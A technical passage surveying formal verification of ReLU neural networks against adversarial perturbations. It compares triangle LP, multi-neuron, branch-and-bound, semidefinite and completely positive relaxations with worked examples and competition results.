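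The exception is ConvBig, where the LP verified 743 images and FastC2V verified 691. ConvBig was the only one of the seven networks with certified training, which tends to make the triangle tight already. A better upper line then helps less, and FastC2V still has only one lower line per neuron, while the LP has two. This explanation fits the results, but one network isn't enough to confirm it.

OptC2V verified more images than any of the other three methods on every network, and took between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the LP. On 6x100, it still certified only about half of the 842 images that might be robust. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but probably not enough to account for the other 413 images.

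### Relaxing several neurons together

The multi-input hull still treats each neuron separately. Another way past the barrier is to relax a group of neurons in the same layer jointly. In 2019 Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced k-ReLU, which relaxes the pre-activations and outputs of up to k unstable neurons together, and used it in their verifier kPoly. The time needed to compute a group's exact hull grows quickly with the size of the group, so PRIMA, a 2022 method by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues, uses approximations that are faster to compute.

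In the running example, the pair (a1, a2) fills only a diamond. The sum ReLU(a1) + ReLU(a2) is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the diamond, such as (2, 0), where it is 2. The joint hull over the diamond therefore gives the exact bound. The joint hull over the box around the diamond would be the same as applying the two triangle relaxations separately, and the bound would be 3. The diamond gives a tighter bound because it captures the known relationship between the two pre-activations.

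On the same seven networks, OptC2V verified more images than kPoly on five. kPoly verified more on 6x100 (441 against 429) and on CIFAR-10 (by one image). kPoly's numbers come from its original paper, so the two methods' times are not comparable. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of constraint, which have similar strength but use different information.

Sometimes only one of the two helps, as with the max(x, y) network, y + ReLU(x − y), for which the triangle LP gave a bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that k-ReLU does no better for any k, because the network has only one unstable neuron and k-ReLU on a single neuron is the triangle relaxation. A relaxation that also includes the stable neuron carrying y gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the output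 is at most 1. The multi-input hull contains the same inequality.

### What convex relaxations cannot do

A natural hope is that a large enough group of neurons would make the bound exact for every network. Mao and colleagues prove that it does not, even for a relaxation that computes the exact convex hull of each whole layer. Their counterexample has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer with outputs

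v1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5), v2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

Later neurons compute |v1 − 1| + |v2 − 1|. When both outputs are positive, they add up to at most 1, and when one of them is between 1 and 2, the other is 0, so the expression is never below 1. But (v1, v2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), so any convex set that contains all the achievable pairs also contains the midpoint of these two, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. If the wrong class's lead is 0.5 − |v1 − 1| − |v2 − 1|, its true maximum is −0.5, but this relaxation cannot give a bound below 0.5.

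Constraints on later layers can't remove the point (1, 1), because each has to allow every point that the earlier layers' relaxation allows. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers jointly does not solve the problem either. For any fixed share of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which jointly relaxing that share leaves an arbitrarily large error. They separate the two parts of such a counterexample with layers that copy their input, adding enough of them that no joint constraint spans both parts. Only a relaxation of all the layers at once is always exact, and computing it amounts to solving the original problem. They call this the "universal convex barrier", and have checked their proofs by computer in the language Lean.

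Multi-neuron relaxations still have an advantage over single-neuron ones when the designer can choose the network. Besides their impossibility result for max(x, y) under the triangle relaxation, Baader and colleagues proved that every continuous piecewise linear function of one input has a network that can be bounded exactly by jointly relaxing a single hidden layer. Their one-input result for the triangle relaxation covers only convex functions and monotone ones.

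Mao and colleagues extend the positive result to any number of inputs. They show that for every continuous piecewise linear function and any fixed input polytope, some network computes the function and has exact bounds under the layer-by-layer hull. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so building the network requires already knowing the range that verification is meant to compute. The result shows that suitable networks exist but gives no practical way to find them.

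### Splitting into cases

Since no practical convex relaxation is always exact, complete verifiers divide the problem. Branch and bound on unstable neurons works as follows:

1. Bound the wrong class's lead over the whole input set. If the bound is below zero, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two cases, one with the constraint a ≥ 0 and z = a, the other with a ≤ 0 and z = 0.
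3. Bound the lead in each case. Close the cases whose bound is below zero and split the others again.
4. Stop when every case is closed, or when the search finds a real adversarial example.

Each split replaces one triangle with an exact equation. The extra constraint on a may also narrow the intervals of other neurons, which shrinks their triangles. Once every neuron is fixed, no triangles remain, so the LP is exact.

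The two-neuron example needs five LPs. The property holds in a case if the bound on z1 + z2 is below 2.5.

| Case | Bound on z1 + z2 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No neuron fixed | 3 | Split the first neuron |
| First neuron off | 2 | Close |
| First neuron on | 3 | Split the second neuron |
| First on, second off | 2 | Close |
| Both on | 2 | Close |

Fixing the first neuron as on does not improve the bound. At x = (1, 1), the first neuron's true output is 2, but the second neuron's pre-activation is 0, and its triangle still allows an output of 1. A verifier may have to split several neurons along the same path before any bound falls below zero.

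A verifier can also split the input set. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* that splitting tightens the LP and that a suitable finite partition removes its error. In the example, splitting the box at x2 = 0 lowers the bound to 8/3 on both halves, which is still too high. Splitting the box into four equal strips lowers the bound to 2.4, which is low enough.

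The position of the cut affects the LP's error, but Anderson and colleagues show that finding the partition that minimizes this error is NP-hard, even with only two parts. They therefore minimize a worst-case estimate of the error, for which they have a formula. The resulting cut need not be parallel to an axis.

Tighter relaxations reduce the number of cases. The multi-input hull, for instance, verified the two-neuron example without splitting. Mao and colleagues compare two searches. One stops splitting only when every neuron is stable, and the other uses the layer-by-layer hull, which can sometimes guarantee an exact bound earlier. In the worst case over all splitting orders, the search with the hull never needs more cases than the first search, and on one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than a search with DeepPoly. But computing the exact hull of a whole layer takes a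 lot of computation for a large network, so fewer cases don't necessarily mean a faster proof.

### Bounding each case without an LP solver

A search may create many thousands of cases, and solving an LP for each one is slow. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead bounds the cases by propagation on a GPU. The α in its name refers to optimizing the slopes of the lower lines, and the β refers to β-CROWN, a method that adds a multiplier for each split.

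To see why the multiplier is necessary, take the case in which the first neuron is on, so that z1 = x1 + x2, and suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on z1. Substitution alone gives −2, from the input (−1, −1). But the neuron is off at that input, so it doesn't belong to this case. Since x1 + x2 ≥ 0 everywhere in the case, subtracting β(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression:

z1 ≥ (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

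The smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is −2·|1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −2, and with β = 1 it is the exact value, 0. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can use gradient steps to improve the multipliers and slopes together, and can stop at any time.

A method called GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to propagation in the same way, with one multiplier per cut. In the running example, the multi-input hull gives the cuts 1 + x2 − z1 ≥ 0 and 1 − x2 − z2 ≥ 0. Adding their left-hand sides to z1 + z2 can't lower its value, and the sum is 2. This gives the exact bound z1 + z2 ≤ 2 without splitting or an LP solver.

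α,β-CROWN also uses BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search itself. The search above closed the case with the first neuron on and the second off. Let δ1 and δ2 be 1 when the neurons are on and 0 when they are off. Any violation must then satisfy δ1 ≤ δ2. But the second neuron being off is enough to rule out a violation, whatever the first one does. The stronger cut δ2 = 1 is therefore valid too, and it applies to every case that is still open.

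In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that are already proved safe and tightens the pre-activation bounds over the rest. Planet similarly uses the conditions for a violation to narrow its intervals. The team writes in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that Clip-and-Verify more than halved both the number of subproblems and the total running time when verifying the stability of neural network controllers.

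### Results from the verification competition

α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in both 2025 and 2026. The table gives the places of selected tools, which come from the reports by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Bound propagation with splits and cuts |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | Several relaxations, with branch and bound on a GPU |
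| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Zonotopes, with splits on inputs or neurons |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Case search that learns from failed combinations |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splits |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | Reachable sets, using an LP solver on a CPU |

Parallel-line relaxations such as DeepZ produce sets called zonotopes. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

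The top four tools in 2026 all combined fast bounds with case splitting. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, came ninth of 13. These rankings are a rough measure of how much splitting helps, because the final score adds up results from every benchmark and so also depends on how many kinds of network a tool can read. SuperSimple entered every benchmark, while nnenum entered only 12.

NeuralSAT still uses Gurobi to solve LPs, and α,β-CROWN needs it for some benchmarks. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use the solver on a mixed-integer program, with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN.

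The competition also shows progress on old problems. In 2017, Reluplex took between seconds and days per property on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and some runs never finished. The organizers now allow 116 seconds per property.

### Where splitting stops working

Splitting s unstable neurons produces up to 2^s cases. A search that splits evenly into a million cases fixes only about 20 neurons in each. If 1,000 neurons are unstable, about 980 triangle relaxations remain in every case, unless the splits also stabilize other neurons. This helps explain why splitting loses much of its effect at larger radii, as Chiu and colleagues observed.

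Timeouts are still common enough to matter, even on networks trained for certification. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional architecture, and its wide version has more neurons per layer.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
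|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the timeouts make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. The wide network's robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the other network's from 66.04% to 72.62%. Ladner and colleagues include Kaulen's warning that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, since a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in reasonable time.

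The largest radius in the table has the fewest timeouts. This need not contradict Chiu and colleagues, because the networks are different. Training for a radius of 8/255 greatly reduces ordinary accuracy and probably keeps many more neurons stable. The effect of a larger radius is clearest when the network stays the same.

Another benchmark, Relusplitter, keeps the function the same and changes only the neurons. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, while every output stays as it was. One identity that makes this possible is

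a = τ + ReLU(a − τ) − ReLU(τ − a),

which holds for any constant τ. If τ lies strictly between l and u, both of the new neurons are unstable, even if the original neuron was always on. For l = 1, u = 3 and τ = 2, the right-hand side should equal 2 at a = 2, but the two triangles allow anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original, but the verifier has two more neurons to split.

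## Semidefinite relaxations compared with the linear program in theory

Extra inequalities and case splits both tighten a linear program. A semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation instead describes each ReLU exactly, using products of variables, and then relaxes those products. On the two-neuron example, this lowers the bound on z1 + z2 from 3 to about 2.41, which is enough to verify the network without splitting any neuron. For a single neuron, however, the basic SDP can be looser than the triangle relaxation, so neither is always tighter.

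### From products to a matrix

The SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues uses the fact that z = max(0, a) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z(z − a) = 0.

The equation makes z equal to either 0 or a, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Bounds can take a similar form. An input x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

These conditions describe the network exactly, so the problem is still as hard as before. The relaxation takes three more steps:

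1. Collect the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs in one column vector v. For the two-neuron example, v = (1, x1, x2, z1, z2).
2. Form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries of v. Every condition is now linear in the entries of P. For example, z1(z1 − x1 − x2) = 0 means that the entry for z1² equals the sum of the entries for x1·z1 and x2·z1.
3. Let the entries of P vary freely, subject to these linear conditions, a top-left entry of 1 and the requirement that P be positive semidefinite.

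A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite if wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. The matrix vvᵀ is always positive semidefinite, because wᵀvvᵀw is the square of w·v. It also has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The relaxation drops the rank requirement, because rank-one matrices do not form a convex set, and keeps the semidefinite one, so the relaxed problem is convex.

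For a deeper network, the SDP applies the same conditions at every layer, treating the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. Bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on each hidden output z add the condition z² ≤ (l + u)z − lu. Raghunathan and colleagues found that without these extra conditions, the SDP failed to certify more than 90% of images.

The matrix has one row for the constant, one for each input and one for each hidden neuron. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, the matrix has 985 rows and 485,605 distinct entries, while the triangle LP has 1,184 variables.

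### Vectors in place of numbers

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. The SDP therefore in effect replaces every number in the network with a vector. Let **e** be the vector for the constant 1, and let **x**, **a** and **z** be the vectors for an input, a pre-activation and an output. The top-left entry of P is 1, so **e** has length 1. The relaxed value z of a neuron's output is the component of **z** along **e**, which is **z**·**e**. If P has rank one, all the vectors lie on the line through **e**, and their dot products equal the products of the numbers they represent.

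The condition z(z − a) = 0 becomes **z**·(**z** − **a**) = 0, so **z** and **z** − **a** are at right angles. This places **z** on the sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to **a**. The sphere has centre **a**/2 and radius |**a**|/2, which limits the component of **z** along **e**:

z ≤ (a + |**a**|)/2.

If **a** lies on the line through **e**, its length is the absolute value of a, and the right-hand side is exactly max(0, a). The relaxation is loose when **a** is not on that line, because its length exceeds its component along **e**, which makes the sphere larger.

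The bounds on the inputs limit how far the vectors can tilt, because the condition x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu confines **x** to the ball whose diameter runs from l**e** to u**e**. This is why conditions on the squares of hidden outputs help in deeper networks.

### A single neuron

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation a is itself the network's input and lies between −1 and 3. At a = 0 the true output z is 0, and the triangle allows values up to 3/4. In the SDP, the bound on a² gives |**a**|² ≤ 2a + 3, so at a = 0 the vector **a** can have length √3 even though its component along **e** is zero. This lets z reach √3/2, or about 0.87.

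For general bounds, the SDP's upper limit on the output is

z ≤ (a + √((l + u)a − lu))/2.

This curve meets the triangle's upper edge at both ends, (l, 0) and (u, u). Between them it lies above the edge, except when l = −u, where the curve and the edge coincide. It cannot pass below the edge, because the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph.

The difference can decide whether verification succeeds. Let the wrong class's lead be z − 0.75a − 0.8, again with a between −1 and 3. The triangle's upper edge is z ≤ 0.75(a + 1), so the LP bounds the lead by −0.05 and verifies the network. In the SDP, z − 0.75a can reach 0.875, at a = 0.5, so the bound on the lead is 0.075 and the result is "unknown".

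The SDP can even overestimate a neuron's largest output. If a lies between −5 and 1, the output is at most 1. The LP gives this maximum exactly, while the SDP allows an output of 1.125, at a = 0.25.

### Why the SDP wins on two neurons

Raghunathan and colleagues used the two-neuron network of the running example to show what the SDP gains when neurons share inputs. The pre-activation vectors are **x1** + **x2** and **x1** − **x2**. Adding the sphere bounds for the two neurons gives

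z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + (|**x1** + **x2**| + |**x1** − **x2**|)/2.

The two lengths on the right are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides **x1** and **x2**. By the parallelogram law, their squares add up to 2|**x1**|² + 2|**x2**|². Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], so neither vector is longer than 1, and the squares of the diagonals add up to at most 4. Two lengths whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. Since x1 is at most 1,

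z1 + z2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The SDP reaches this value when **x1** = **e** and **x2** is a unit vector perpendicular to **e**. Both pre-activations then equal 1, and both outputs are about 1.21. The wrong class's lead, z1 + z2 − 2.5, is at most about −0.09, so the SDP verifies a network that the triangle LP could not.

The vector picture also explains the LP's bound of 3. With l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle's upper edge is z ≤ (a + 2)/2, which is the sphere bound with |**a**| = 2, the greatest length that either pre-activation vector can have. The LP in effect uses this length for both neurons at once. In the SDP the two vectors can't both have length 2, because if **x1** + **x2** has length 2, then **x1** − **x2** has length 0.

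A verifier can combine the two relaxations. The SDP already contains z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, so it lacks only the triangle's upper edge, which is a linear constraint and easy to add. Every solution of the combined problem then satisfies all the constraints of the triangle LP, so the combined bound is at least as tight as the LP's if both use the same pre-activation bounds. An SDP with loose interval bounds could still give a looser bound than LP-ALL.

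For the single neuron with a between −1 and 3, adding the upper edge restores the exact bound of 0.75 on z − 0.75a. In the two-neuron example, adding the upper edges does not change the SDP's bound, because the SDP's best point has outputs of 1.21 and the edges allow outputs up to 1.5.

### A gap that grows with the network

The two-neuron example shows that the SDP can be tighter, but not how much tighter it is in a larger network. Raghunathan and colleagues answer this for a network with random weights. It has d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and one hidden layer of m neurons with no bias terms. Each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the goal is to maximize the sum of the m outputs.

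The LP's value is at least md/2, whatever the signs. Each pre-activation ranges from −d to d, so at x = 0 every neuron's triangle allows an output of d/2.

The SDP's value is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, except with probability at most e^−(m+d). In the vector picture, a short version of the proof runs as follows:

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of m outputs is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares. Each output is at most the length of its vector **z**.
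2. Each **z** lies on a sphere with **a** as its diameter, so **z** is no longer than **a**.
3. The weight matrix W turns the input vectors into the pre-activation vectors. The squared lengths of the latter therefore add up to at most ‖W‖² times the sum for the inputs, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Each of the d input vectors has length at most 1, so the total is at most ‖W‖²d.
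4. Together these steps bound the SDP's value by ‖W‖√(md). A standard result on random matrices bounds ‖W‖ by a constant times √m + √d, with the stated probability.

The ratio of the LP's value to the SDP's therefore grows at least in proportion to the square root of m or d, whichever is smaller.

A rough calculation suggests that the SDP's bound is within a constant factor of the best possible. At a random corner of the input box, each pre-activation is a sum of d random signs, so the average output of a neuron is about 0.4√d, and some corner gives a total of at least about 0.4m√d. If each input instead takes the sign of the sum of its weights, the pre-activations typically add up to about 0.8d√m, and the outputs add up to at least as much. The true maximum is therefore of the same order as the SDP's bound, while the LP's error grows without limit relative to that maximum.

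The whole gap comes from the triangle relaxation. The network has a single hidden layer, so its pre-activation bounds of −d and d are already exact, and LP-ALL gives the same value.

The multi-input hull, which relaxes each neuron together with its inputs, does not close the gap either. Every neuron outputs d at one corner of the input box and 0 at the opposite corner. The average of these two states has x = 0 and an output of d/2, and any convex relaxation of the neuron must include it. Relaxing the neurons separately therefore always allows a total of md/2. On the two-neuron example, however, the same hull gives the exact bound of 2, which the SDP does not reach, so neither relaxation is always tighter than the other.

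The theorem covers random signs and equal output weights. It proves that a large gap is possible, but the size of the gap for a trained network has to be measured.

### When the SDP is exact

The SDP gives the true maximum if one of its optimal matrices has rank one, because such a matrix corresponds to a real input. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) examines when this happens. It mainly covers a variant of the usual problem in which the goal is to find the smallest change to the input, in Euclidean distance, that brings the hidden layer's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

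For one neuron, the conditions under which the SDP is exact are fully known. Suppose the input starts at −1 and the output must come within ρ of 1. If ρ is below 1, the input has to rise to 1 − ρ, a distance of 2 − ρ; otherwise, it doesn't have to change. The SDP gives the exact distance when ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1, but not in between. At ρ = 0.75, for example, the true distance is 1.25 and the SDP's lower bound is about 1.15.

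The set of acceptable vectors **x** is bounded by a hyperbola whose axis is the line through **e**. The SDP finds the point of this set nearest to the starting input. If the starting input is close enough to the set, the nearest point is the tip of the hyperbola, which lies on the axis, and the relaxation is exact. If the input is further away, the nearest point lies on the hyperbola's side, and the solution is a vector that no real input produces.

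Zhang extends the result to a full hidden layer under conditions that he calls mild. Except in the trivial case where no change is needed, ρ must be well below the smallest target output, and the original pre-activations must be close enough to the target. But if ρ is below every target output, every neuron must be on in any acceptable solution. The exact problem is then already convex, so the theorem does not cover the on-or-off choices that make verification hard.

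For the ordinary problem, in which an attack only has to make the wrong class win, Zhang reports that the SDP is generally loose. It can be loose even with one hidden layer. In the two-neuron example, the SDP gives a bound of 2.41, while the true maximum is 2.

### What goes wrong with several layers

Adding a second layer usually makes the SDP relaxation inexact, even where it was exact for one layer. Zhang explains this with a network that applies the ReLU twice to the same number. The second ReLU doesn't change the network's output, because ReLU(ReLU(a)) = ReLU(a), but it changes the SDP.

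Let a lie between −1 and 1, and consider a = 0. After one ReLU, the SDP allows an output z of up to 0.5. The vector for the second ReLU's output lies on a sphere whose diameter is the first output's vector **z**, so the second output can reach (z + |**z**|)/2. Reducing z below 0.5 allows a longer vector **z**, which can increase the second output. With z = 0.43 and |**z**| = 0.87, the second output reaches 0.65. Adding the condition z² ≤ z, which holds because the first output lies between 0 and 1, reduces this to 0.60, still above the 0.5 allowed after one ReLU.

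A practical verifier would detect that the second neuron is always on and replace it with a linear equation. The same tilting can occur at unstable neurons in deeper layers, where the verifier cannot make this replacement.

Zhang's experiments with the least-squares problem on MNIST fit this explanation. The SDP was exact in up to 100% of test cases with only the first layer of a convolutional network, but in 0% with two or more layers.

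### Exactness for neurons that share few inputs

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) proves exactness results that apply directly to verification. They concern DeepSDP, a related method that Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, whose dual is an SDP of the kind described here. For a single neuron, the SDP finds the exact range of the output if the midpoint of the pre-activation's interval is at or above zero. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The intervals from −3 to 1 and from −5 to 1 both fail it, yet the SDP's largest output is still correct for the first. For the second, the SDP gave 1.125 instead of 1.

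The result applies only to the output z. For an input a between −1 and 3, the midpoint is 1, but the SDP was still loose for z − 0.75a, which also depends on a.

The result extends to a box of inputs when each neuron has its own input, because the problem then splits into separate one-neuron problems. Such a layer has none of the interaction between neurons that makes the SDP attractive.

The paper also states that the SDP is exact for any one-layer network if the inputs form a ball. A small counterexample uses three weight vectors in the plane, each of length √2 and at 120 degrees to the others, with two neurons, ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(−w·x), for each weight vector w. The six outputs add up to |w1·x| + |w2·x| + |w3·x|, which is at most 2√2, or about 2.83, when x has length at most 1. In the SDP, the two input vectors can be perpendicular to each other and to **e**, each with length 1/√2. Every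 pre-activation vector then has length 1, every output can be 1/2, and the total can be 3. The error seems to be that the proof treats certain multipliers as constants although they change with the neuron vectors.

A later result allows a little interaction, with a stronger relaxation. Sum-of-squares relaxations form a sequence in which higher orders use products of more variables. The basic SDP corresponds to order 1, and order 2 uses products of up to four variables. Under standard conditions the bounds converge to the true maximum as the order rises, but the problems quickly become very large. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations*, prove that order 2 is already exact for a one-layer network over a box if three conditions hold:

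- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron.
- Both neurons of such a pair depend on the shared inputs through the same weighted sum, up to a factor.
- Whatever the shared inputs are, each neuron's private inputs can still switch it on or off.

ReLU(x1 + x3/2) and ReLU(x2 − x3/2), with inputs between −1 and 1, form such a pair. They share only x3, which can shift each pre-activation by at most 1/2, while the unshared input, x1 or x2, can shift it by up to 1. The objective must also depend on the shared inputs only through their common weighted sum.

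The proof breaks the network into single neurons and pairs. It describes the convex hull for each pair using the two extreme values of the shared sum, then combines the separate certificates into one for the whole layer. The relaxation can therefore use small blocks of variables instead of one large matrix.

The running example does not meet the conditions, because its neurons depend on two different combinations of the shared inputs, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and have no private inputs. A fully connected image classifier is much further from meeting them, since all the neurons in its first layer normally share every pixel.

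### Smaller matrices and more linear constraints

Since the basic SDP is usually loose for the networks people want to verify, much of the later work adds constraints to it. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) builds on a layer-wise SDP that Batten and colleagues published in 2021. The layer-wise SDP replaces the single large matrix with one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, and requires the matrices to agree on the layer they share. For 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the single matrix would have 1,285 rows, while the layer-wise version has one matrix with 885 rows and four with 201.

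Without further constraints, the layer-wise SDP gives the same bound as the original, because each layer depends only on the one before it. Batten and colleagues then added the triangle's upper edge, which made the relaxation at least as tight as both the original SDP and the triangle LP with the same pre-activation bounds.

Lan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the matrix entries that represent products. Positive semidefiniteness keeps these entries from being too small, in a certain sense, but sets no matching upper limit, so they can differ from the products they represent. They tighten the relaxation by multiplying known inequalities together. For example, if an input x is at most u and an output z is at least 0, then z(u − x) ≥ 0. This is linear in the entries of the matrix, so the relaxation can include it as a cut. Other cuts come from multiplying the inequality for the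 triangle's upper edge at one neuron by the output of another.

Any selection of these cuts gives a valid bound at least as tight as the layer-wise SDP's, but two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons give 49,800 inequalities. Lan and colleagues therefore use only the cuts that link an output to the previous layer, and add them in stages, starting with the inputs that have the largest weights.

On the two-neuron example, these cuts leave the bound at 2.41, because the SDP's best point satisfies all of them. DeepSDP can include another type of constraint for each pair of neurons, based on the fact that the ReLU's slope between any two points is between 0 and 1, but this also leaves the bound at 2.41.

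A different product, (z1 − a1)(z2 − a2), does exclude that point. Both factors are nonnegative for every real input, so their product is too, but the matrix at the SDP's best point gives it the value −0.21. Lan and colleagues considered products of this kind but left them out because they held that positive semidefiniteness already implies them. Positive semidefiniteness does imply that the square of z1 − a1 is nonnegative, but the example shows that it doesn't imply the same for the product of two different terms.

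### An exact convex formulation

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) includes all such products and identifies what would make the relaxation exact. It represents each neuron by two nonnegative variables, z and n = z − a, whose product must be zero. It turns each inequality into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable.

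Any positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, P = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + …. We can read each vector as a candidate state of the network. The relaxed values of the neurons are weighted averages over these candidates. If every candidate were a real state, the relaxation would be exact, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the values being averaged.

Linear equations cause no difficulty, because Brown and colleagues include each one twice, once as it stands and once squared. For example, if a quantity averages 5 over the candidates and its square averages 25, its variance is zero, so it equals 5 in every candidate. This argument holds for any positive semidefinite matrix.

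Ordinary SDPs fail at the ReLU condition because the matrix only guarantees that the products z·n sum to zero across the candidates. If candidates may contain negative numbers, a positive product from one can cancel a negative product from another. Requiring all entries to be nonnegative prevents this, since no product can then be negative and each must be zero.

A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms vvᵀ in which each v has only nonnegative entries. Brown and colleagues prove that requiring P to be completely positive gives exactly the true maximum. The problem is convex and its other constraints are linear, so all the difficulty of verification is in this one condition. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

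The practical version is the doubly non-negative relaxation, which requires P to be positive semidefinite with nonnegative entries but does not require nonnegative candidates. This is equivalent to the completely positive condition for matrices with up to four rows, but not for larger ones. The relaxation is also the lowest level of a hierarchy by Pablo Parrilo, whose higher levels approach the completely positive condition using increasingly large SDPs.

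### What nonnegative products add

For a single neuron with an interval of inputs, the doubly non-negative relaxation already implies the triangle. The argument uses two products of nonnegative terms, z(u − a) ≥ 0 and n(a − l) ≥ 0. Since a = z − n and z·n = 0, they become

|**z**|² ≤ uz and |**n**|² ≤ −ln.

The vectors **z** and **n** are perpendicular, so the squares of the components of **e** in their two directions add up to at most 1. These squares are z²/|**z**|² and n²/|**n**|², which are at least z/u and n/(−l). Therefore

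z/u + (z − a)/(−l) ≤ 1,

and this rearranges to z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), the triangle's upper edge. The same argument works for every unstable neuron in the first hidden layer when the inputs form a box. A verifier that uses this relaxation does not need to add the triangle there, and the basic SDP's weakness on single neurons disappears.

The relaxation also excludes the SDP's best point in the two-neuron example, because the product (z1 − a1)(z2 − a2) is negative there. That point is unique apart from rotations of the vectors, so excluding it lowers the bound below 2.41. The bound stays above 2 because a matrix with three candidates satisfies all the conditions and gives about 2.08. Two of the candidates are close to the real states at inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the third contains negative numbers that the other two offset.

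| Relaxation | Upper bound on z1 + z2 |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 |
| Triangle LP | 3 |
| SDP, with or without the triangle's upper edges | 2.41 |
| Layer-wise SDP with the cuts of Lan and colleagues | 2.41 |
| Doubly non-negative relaxation | Between 2.08 and 2.41 |
| Completely positive program | 2 (exact) |
| LP with the multi-input hull | 2 (exact) |

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) states that the completely positive program is exact and that the doubly non-negative relaxation is at least as tight as the basic SDP. It does not prove a ranking between the doubly non-negative relaxation and the layer-wise SDP with cuts. Neither set of constraints obviously contains the other, since the cuts also use upper bounds on hidden outputs.

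They also tested how often the doubly non-negative relaxation is exact on small random networks with two inputs. They generated 100 networks for each configuration of width and depth, and compared the bounds with exact values from a mixed-integer solver. The relaxation was exact in all but two cases, while the basic SDP became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper. The nonnegativity conditions seem to account for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Brown and colleagues in which omitting these conditions produced relative errors between 100 and 10,000. Whether the relaxation is exact as often for larger, trained networks remains an open question.

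## Linear and semidefinite bounds compared in experiments

In theory, neither relaxation is always better, but on trained networks the SDP has outperformed the LP in nearly every published comparison, often by a wide margin. The margin depends on how the network was trained, which pre-activation bounds the LP uses, and how well the solver handles the SDP.

### The 2018 test on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two relaxations on 1,000 random MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, using three networks. Two of them, used earlier to illustrate the LP's looseness, have one hidden layer of 500 neurons each. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3, three times the test radius.

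| Training | Error under PGD | Not certified by the SDP | Not certified by the LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| LP-based | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Adversarial | 9% | 18% | 100% |

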